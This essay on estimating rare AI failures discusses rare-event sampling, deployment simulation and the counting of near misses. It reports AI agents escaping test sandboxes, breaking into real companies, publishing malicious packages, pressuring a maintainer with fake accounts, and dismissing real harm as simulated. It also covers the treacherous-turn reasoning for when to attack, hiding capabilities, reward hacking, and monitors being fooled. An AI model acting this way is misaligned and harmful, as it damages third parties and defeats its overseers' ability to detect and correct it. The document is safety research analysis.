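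*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out a weakness in the comparison. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule could not handle estimates of exactly zero, which some methods often gave. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have for a real model.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

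Several methods from 2026 break one very small probability into a product of larger ones. The analyst chooses a measure of closeness to failure and a series of levels, L₁ to L_K, with failure at the last, and calculates

P(failure) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(reach L_K, given L_K₋₁).

Suppose there are six levels and one case in ten at each level reaches the next. The analyst starts with 1,000 random cases and keeps the 100 or so that reach the first level. They copy these with slight variations to get 1,000 new cases at that level, then repeat. After 6,000 cases, multiplying the six fractions gives an estimate of 1 in a million. If the cases at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and random sampling would need about 19 million cases to be as precise.

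The formula resembles an event tree, but its stages are degrees of closeness to failure instead of safeguards. The estimate is reliable only if closeness is measured well. If some failures come from cases that seem far from failure until the last moment, the analyst will probably discard those cases early.

Parulekar and Liu applied this to the activations of Wu and Hilton's small models. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, their method was more accurate than activation extrapolation in two of the three models and about equal in the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation could score better because it tends to overestimate. Their estimates also depend on a fitted description of normal activations, and an error in that description affects the estimates.

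Other versions differ mainly in how they choose which cases to keep. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal state to judge which partly written answers are likely to end in failure. *SCARCE* (2026) uses a learned measure of closeness. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adapts a staged method from structural engineering to models whose internals the analyst cannot see.

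### Forecasts checked against real use

Most of these studies used an invented deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) instead compared forecasts with what OpenAI's models did after release. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer and had the new model write a replacement. A grading model counted instances of 20 types of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

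Among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. On the types where they could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the tests 54%. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

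The correlation overstates how well the simulation predicts, because some types of misbehaviour are far more common than others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 types, but it did better among the types whose rates had changed, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11.

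The largest forecasting error was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, while changes in what users were asking mattered less. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

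Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test using WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on those conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports that the company has used such results to inform deployment decisions.

These are forecasts of fairly common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at all would be about 10%. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance sampling again.

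Estimating the rate of rare failures also requires a very accurate grader. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in a million, then 10 million answers will produce about 1,000 false alarms and ten real failures. The results also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of incidents by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. It finds that the comparison between models changes if failures include answers that merely fail to refuse or are gibberish.

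### One bad answer and a long course of action

All these methods work best when the catastrophe is a single bad answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, because the analyst can repeat the query, a grader can recognise the answer, and the answer would be just as harmful if it appeared in a test. But many worries about AI systems that act on their own involve a long series of actions. Even Jones and colleagues' forecasts of power-seeking were about single answers to two-option questions.

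In a long task, the analyst can sample the model's actions repeatedly but can't reproduce how the world would respond to them. An agent working on a company's software may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result affects what it does next. Angell and colleagues note that extending their method even to longer conversations would require a model of how users reply. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

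Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by having another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave that model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to some services. A separate model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without these aids, it was wrong only 11.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic on ordinary work, but it doesn't show how an agent would behave in a situation that never arose in those sessions.

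Suppose an agent would delete a company's backups only if its task was blocked, the backups were in the way and it had found an administrator's password. If one session in 10 million meets all three conditions, a test set of 100,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including one. In the other sessions, the agent's probability of deleting the backups might be practically zero at every step, so there would be no rising series of scores to extrapolate. Each step might also look harmless to a grader that reads them one at a time.

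An analyst who thought of this situation could build it, run the agent in it 1,000 times and measure how often it deletes the backups. To estimate the rate of deletions in real use, the analyst would also need to know how often the situation occurs there, which the test does not measure. The calculation is then an event tree, with a measured probability for the agent's choice and an estimated probability for the circumstances. It covers only the situations that somebody thought to build.

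## Would an AI catastrophe be preceded by near misses that could be counted?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several real organisations, mostly during tests that developers thought they had sealed off from the internet. No catastrophe followed, so these incidents are candidate precursors. They can help estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe if it would have the same causes. But if the catastrophe came from a model that behaved well until it could do great harm, there might be no near misses to count.

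### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

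After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find hidden data. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, they did.

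| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour, after 15 systems had run it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and downloaded users' data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
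| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the company was real and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine after trying and failing to abandon its task | The run used up its allowance of tokens |

PyPI's automatic removal was the only safeguard that stopped anything. No monitor interrupted a run, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the break-ins. The research model stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic reran it from the same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

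The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July, during a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm, so it was a near miss in the strict sense. The break-ins did some harm, so they were milder outcomes on the same scale as a catastrophe, which might be a similar attack on a hospital network or on software installed on millions of computers.

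To turn these counts into rates, an analyst needs the exposure. For OpenAI's 19 cases, that would be the number of tasks its agents ran and the share of them that OpenAI examined. The AISI test gives a rate of about one run in five, with a 95% interval of 10% to 36%. Anthropic's first search found six runs among 141,006, or one in 23,500. Its wider search of about 481 million transcripts found seven, or one in 69 million. The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 14 million, mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts came from settings where the model had no reason to attack anything or no way to reach a real target.

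The counts may also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed the incident involving Opus 4.6, which had happened in January.

### An event tree for the malicious package

The Mythos 5 incident is the best documented, so it is a good candidate for an event tree like those used for reactors. The table lists the steps from the configuration error to an imagined catastrophe.

| Branch | Evidence | Probability |
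|---|---|---|
| A test is open to the internet by mistake | Four known incidents, all in one partner's tests | Unknown |
| The model cannot finish its task by permitted means | Anthropic does not know how often this happens in real use | Unknown |
| The model takes a severely harmful action | 82% of runs in Anthropic's simulated version; 21% of AISI's runs, on a looser definition | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| No monitor stops it | No live monitor was watching for this | About 1 at the time |
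| PyPI accepts the package and someone installs it | Happened in the one known case | Unknown |
| The package reaches a system whose loss would be catastrophic | None of 15 | Below about 0.2 |
| The model goes on to cause the catastrophe | None | Unknown |

If the first two branches have already occurred, probabilities of 0.8 for the harmful action, 0.2 for reaching a critical system and 1 for everything else give an upper limit on q of about 16%. The lower limit is zero. The 0.2 comes from applying the rule of three to the 15 systems. That rule assumes a random sample, and these systems are hardly a random sample of the world's computers, because at least some were automatic scanners that install packages to check them for malware.

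In the reactor tree, thousands of generator tests supported each branch. In the AI tree, the best-measured branch is the model's own behaviour, which developers can test as often as they like. The branches about the outside world each have one case or none as evidence.

The monitoring branch has since changed. Anthropic now runs monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox (the closed environment it is supposed to stay in) or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it reports that they reliably catch this behaviour. But another of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor, itself a language model, accepted this and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about half. The model and the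 monitor failed for the same reason, so their branches are not independent.

### Do milder failures track worse ones?

Tests provide rates with a known exposure. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is plainly better than Mythos 5 on this measure, but whether it is also 13 times less likely to cause a catastrophe depends on the conditions for a valid link, the first of which is that the milder and the worse behaviour share a cause.

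After its incidents, Anthropic built two sets of simulations that allow a rough check. In one, the model could finish an ordinary coding task only by probing or breaking its sandbox. In the other, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the permitted network. The researchers counted severely harmful actions in this second set, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person.

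| Model | Tried to escape the sandbox | Took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.22, or −0.26 without Mythos 5. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in a third of the runs in the other test, even though using escape attempts as the precursor would have suggested it was almost harmless there. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

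Anthropic also looked for mild biased reasoning during training, such as a model arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. Late in training, Mythos 5 did this in 2.0% of episodes, compared with 2.6% for Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Opus 5 and 2.5% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 therefore had the lowest rate of the four, although it later behaved worst. The rates are hard to compare because the training tasks differed between models, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild form relates to the severe one.

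A more specific precursor predicted harm in the simulations somewhat better. In certain computer-use tasks, Anthropic counted reckless or dishonest acts that the model justified by saying that the environment was simulated, as Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident. Late in training, the rate was 0.14% for Mythos 5, higher than for Opus 4.6 (0.089%), Opus 4.8 (0.074%) or Mythos 5.1 (0.022%). Opus 5 had a still higher rate, 0.21%, but was much less harmful than Mythos 5 in the simulations.

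A link can also be real but too weak to be very useful. OpenAI found that conversations where the user's mood soured were about twice as likely to contain a violation of its rules for model behaviour. If one in 1,000 ordinary conversations contains a violation, then about two in 1,000 soured ones do, and the other 998 contain none.

### Why incident databases do not give rates

Public databases of AI incidents are mostly built from news reports, so they mostly contain events that journalists noticed. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news stories into incidents and hazards, which are events that could have done harm. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), has a description written by AI and covers "multiple cases", so the number of events is uncertain.

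Transcripts that users post online have a similar problem. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on the social network X, or about one in 260. The study also found a fivefold rise in six months. But people tend to post a conversation because something odd happened in it, so the rate among all conversations must be far lower. The rise could reflect more users, more capable agents or more interest in the subject, as well as worse behaviour.

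*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a more careful list from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against what the user intended. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This suggests only that Anthropic published more, not that its agents misbehave seven times as often. METR also included only the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests, and warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

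At least one company did withhold some near misses. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and that the public learned of it only when outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages. The activity began in mid-May, two months before the Hugging Face disclosure. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out repeats is sensible for a company that wants to publicise new kinds of danger, but it makes the disclosed incidents unsuitable for estimating a rate.

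OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting such incidents, and Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process with clear criteria. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports include specific details of what happened and that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators. This information would help analysts estimate q for each incident, much as plant records do for reactor events. To estimate a precursor rate, analysts would also need companies to publish how much their agents ran and how thoroughly the logs were searched.

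The exposure would have to include work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

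### A model that waits

Better reporting would not help if the dangerous model produced no incidents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). A model with hidden aims behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaving would lead its developers to correct it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it stops cooperating. In the terms used here, the whole risk lies on a bypass route, and the model's record before the turn is the same as a harmless model's.

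How complete the silence would be depends on what the model stands to gain and lose. Let p be its chance of success, G the value of success to the model and L the cost of failure. An attempt is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

p > L/(G + L).

If being caught is as bad for the model as success is good, it waits until its chance of success reaches 50%, and half of these first attempts fail. If success is nine times as good as being caught is bad, it tries at 10%, and developers would normally see a failed attempt before a successful one. If being caught is 99 times as bad as success is good, it waits until 99%, and developers would almost never have a failed attempt to count.

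An impatient model is therefore more likely than a patient one to make a failed attempt that serves as a warning. A model that expects its developers to replace it next month has less to lose by trying early. A model that overestimates its chances of success would also try too soon.

A patient model might hide its abilities as well as its aims. Anthropic once argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since developers give more responsibility to models that seem capable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disagreed, because a misaligned model might benefit from misleading researchers about the trend while it waits for a better opportunity.

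No one has shown that any of the 2026 incidents involved such waiting. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. This is reassuring about those runs, but an analyst would expect the same findings if only models that are not waiting cause visible incidents.

### Behaving differently in a test

A model would need some way to tell when misbehaviour would benefit it, and one clue is whether it is being tested. It has become very common for models to believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

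A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make a test rate almost meaningless. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and never misbehaves when it does. A measured misbehavior rate of 3.1% would then mean that it misbehaves in 78% of the remaining scenarios. If suspicion made no difference, the rate without it would also be 3.1%. The 78% is an illustration, not an estimate, because the 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests of Mythos 5.2, and a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it is in one.

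An informal experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives some evidence about the size of the effect. Peralice gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If suspicion lowered Mythos 5.2's rate by the same factor as Fable 5.2's, about five, its rate without suspicion would be about 13%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

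Anthropic measures a model's awareness of being tested by looking at its internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse. An analyst needs to know the size of that effect to correct the measured rate of near misses.

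The correction could also go the other way, because a test that models easily recognise might overstate how often they misbehave in real use. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes work by Google DeepMind in which recognising an artificial scenario did not reliably improve Gemini's behaviour. When Gemini took the scenario for a puzzle or a capture-the-flag exercise, it acted unethically more often. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its capture-the-flag simulations, where the model had described the situation as fake in some way in every run that included a severely harmful action.

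In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 caused real damage because it treated the real internet as a simulation, a belief that would have been harmless in a proper test. When Anthropic reran the model with stronger evidence that the environment was real, it mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because an analyst who discarded such runs would have discarded the closest precursors of the PyPI incident.

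Newer models have behaved better in reconstructions of these incidents, but the reason is unclear. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether it is better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If it is better training, the precursor rate has fallen in real use too, but if it is awareness of being tested, the rate may have fallen only in tests.

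More realistic tests would not catch a model that behaved as if it were being tested until it had proof that it was in real use. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes making real use look more like a test, so that such proof is hard to find. If this worked, it might prevent the catastrophe, but the model would also keep behaving well, so analysts would have no near misses to count.

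### Other ways the link can break

Developers train models not to do what tests detect. This can lower the count of near misses more than the risk, as it did at the plant that repaired its noisy faults first. On peralice's benchmark of tempting shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate of the next best model, Opus 5.5. But peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 did. In some runs, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers its own code used, and peralice at first thought the grader's warnings about these runs were false alarms.

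The escalation probability, q, also changes as models become more capable. The Claude models in the first three incidents got into real systems with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, while OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw. An agent that can exploit unknown flaws can reach many more systems from the same starting point, so its q is higher. If the newer model were about 13 times as likely to turn an escape into a catastrophe, that would cancel out the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test, but nobody has measured this ratio.

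Copies of the same model are also unlikely to fail independently. All four Opus 4.7 runs mistook the same company for their target. The seven runs are therefore closer to four independent events, and may be closer to one because all four incidents took place in tests from one partner.

Shared flaws matter even more for the order of events. Suppose a million copies of an agent each meet a dangerous trigger about once in ten million sessions, at different times. Isolated incidents will probably come first, and developers can respond to them. If the trigger is instead a public event that all copies read about on the same day, the first incident and the millionth could be hours apart. The long-run rate per session could be the same in both cases.

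### Why there might be warning after all

The argument for expecting near misses is that serious AI failures have so far resembled earlier, milder ones. Anthropic regards the break-ins involving its models as more severe cases of failures it had already described. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to search for users' credentials. Both cases involved recklessness or biased reasoning, so a list of precursors based on them would have included the behaviours that later appeared in the break-ins.

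A count of near misses would not have predicted how severe they could become. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that it could not finish. In tests at the time, this version was slightly worse, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake, and says its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

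An experiment gives stronger evidence of a shared cause than any of the correlations. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its released models on it. None carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score without doing the work, attacked in 38% of runs, with an interval of roughly 26% to 52%. The researchers increased the milder behaviour themselves, and the worse behaviour increased with it. The experiment doesn't show how many attacks could happen without any reward hacking beforehand.

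Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, sees a shared cause in OpenAI's milder cases too. He regards agents getting around a restriction to finish an assigned task as an early form of the classic failure, in which a powerful system pursues its instructions by means that nobody wanted. If catastrophes come from this sort of overeager persistence, weaker models should cause smaller versions of them first, since a reckless model has no reason to behave well until it becomes more powerful.

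Early attempts at concealment have been clumsy as well. Of METR's 44 cases, 25 involved some deception, and five included steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, but agents that had succeeded at this would be less likely to appear on the list.

METR (2026) tested the monitors by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks and play the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost at once. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The warning that monitors get from reading such notes would weaken if future models could plan without writing anything down.

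A catastrophe caused by recklessness would therefore probably come after near misses, some of which may already have happened. There is no comparable reason to expect near misses before a catastrophe caused by a patient and deceptive model.

### Arguing from good behaviour

AI developers must consider both possibilities in their risk reports, which often rely on the absence of worse misbehaviour. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. If a model cannot hide its plans, finding no dangerous plans in its record is good evidence that it has none.

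METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without spelling it out and without the tests making it obvious. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. The second reason is sound, but it will stop applying as models improve.

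A likelihood ratio measures how much evidence the clean record provides. Suppose an analyst thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes the tests, a dangerous model that does not hide its behaviour passes 2% of the time, and a dangerous model that hides it always passes. The table shows how far a clean record lowers the 10% estimate.

| Share of dangerous models that would hide it | How many times as likely a clean record is from a harmless model | Chance that the model is dangerous, after a clean record |
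|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.2% |
| One in ten | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Half | 2 | 5.4% |
| All | 1 | 10% |

More testing helps detect only the dangerous models that do not hide their behaviour. If one dangerous model in ten would hide its behaviour, even perfect tests of the others could not bring the final figure below about 1.1%. METR objected, in effect, that Opus 4 might belong further down the table than Anthropic assumed.

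Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* uses a similar argument for Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model. The report raised the assessed risk from very low to low. Its most important claim is that the models probably cannot plan or act against their developers without leaving evidence that Anthropic would detect. It also argues that a model trying to cause harm inside the company would probably try many times, monitors would see many of the attempts, and someone would notice at least one and respond.

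This last argument, that precursors would come first, assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts and the monitors have a 40% chance of catching each one. The chance of missing all 20 is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the monitors have a blind spot for this kind of attempt and catch only 1% of them, the chance of missing all 20 rises to about 1 in 12. Such a blind spot is easy to imagine, since in the PyPI incident the model's reasoning misled the transcript monitor for the same reason at almost every step.

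The dates also show how a lack of evidence can mislead. The August report covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July and found its first three incidents by the next day. The Opus 4.6 incident had happened in January, and the earliest of the other three in April. On 15 July, a record with no known break-ins was almost as likely if break-ins had occurred as if they had not, because nobody had looked for them.

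Outside reviewers can check how thoroughly a company has searched for incidents only if the company lets them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the August report. Anthropic could veto its publication, although it redacted nothing. Anthropic has since given METR much wider access to investigate the four incidents. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence, including that its models never attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. To support that claim, an evaluator would need to know how many transcripts the developer searched and how many planted examples the search found.

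Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would reject the 10% that the table starts from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a credible probability needs either a set of similar past cases or a well-tested theory. Human extinction by AI has neither, so they regard published estimates as guesses that look more precise than they are.

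This is a strong objection to any single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe, including one built from precursors, because several branches of the event tree have no data. It has less force against narrower estimates. Agents have now broken into companies during tests, and a developer that published its exposure could estimate, without guessing, how often that happens.

The likelihood ratio also does not depend on the 10% prior. If one dangerous model in ten would hide its behaviour, a clean record is 8.5 times as likely from a harmless model, whether an analyst starts at 1% or 50%. But the one-in-ten figure is open to the same objection as the prior. The nearest thing to a sample of dangerous models is the set researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic's August report says that its own examples were easy to detect, but this is little evidence about a model that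 had learned to hide its behaviour.
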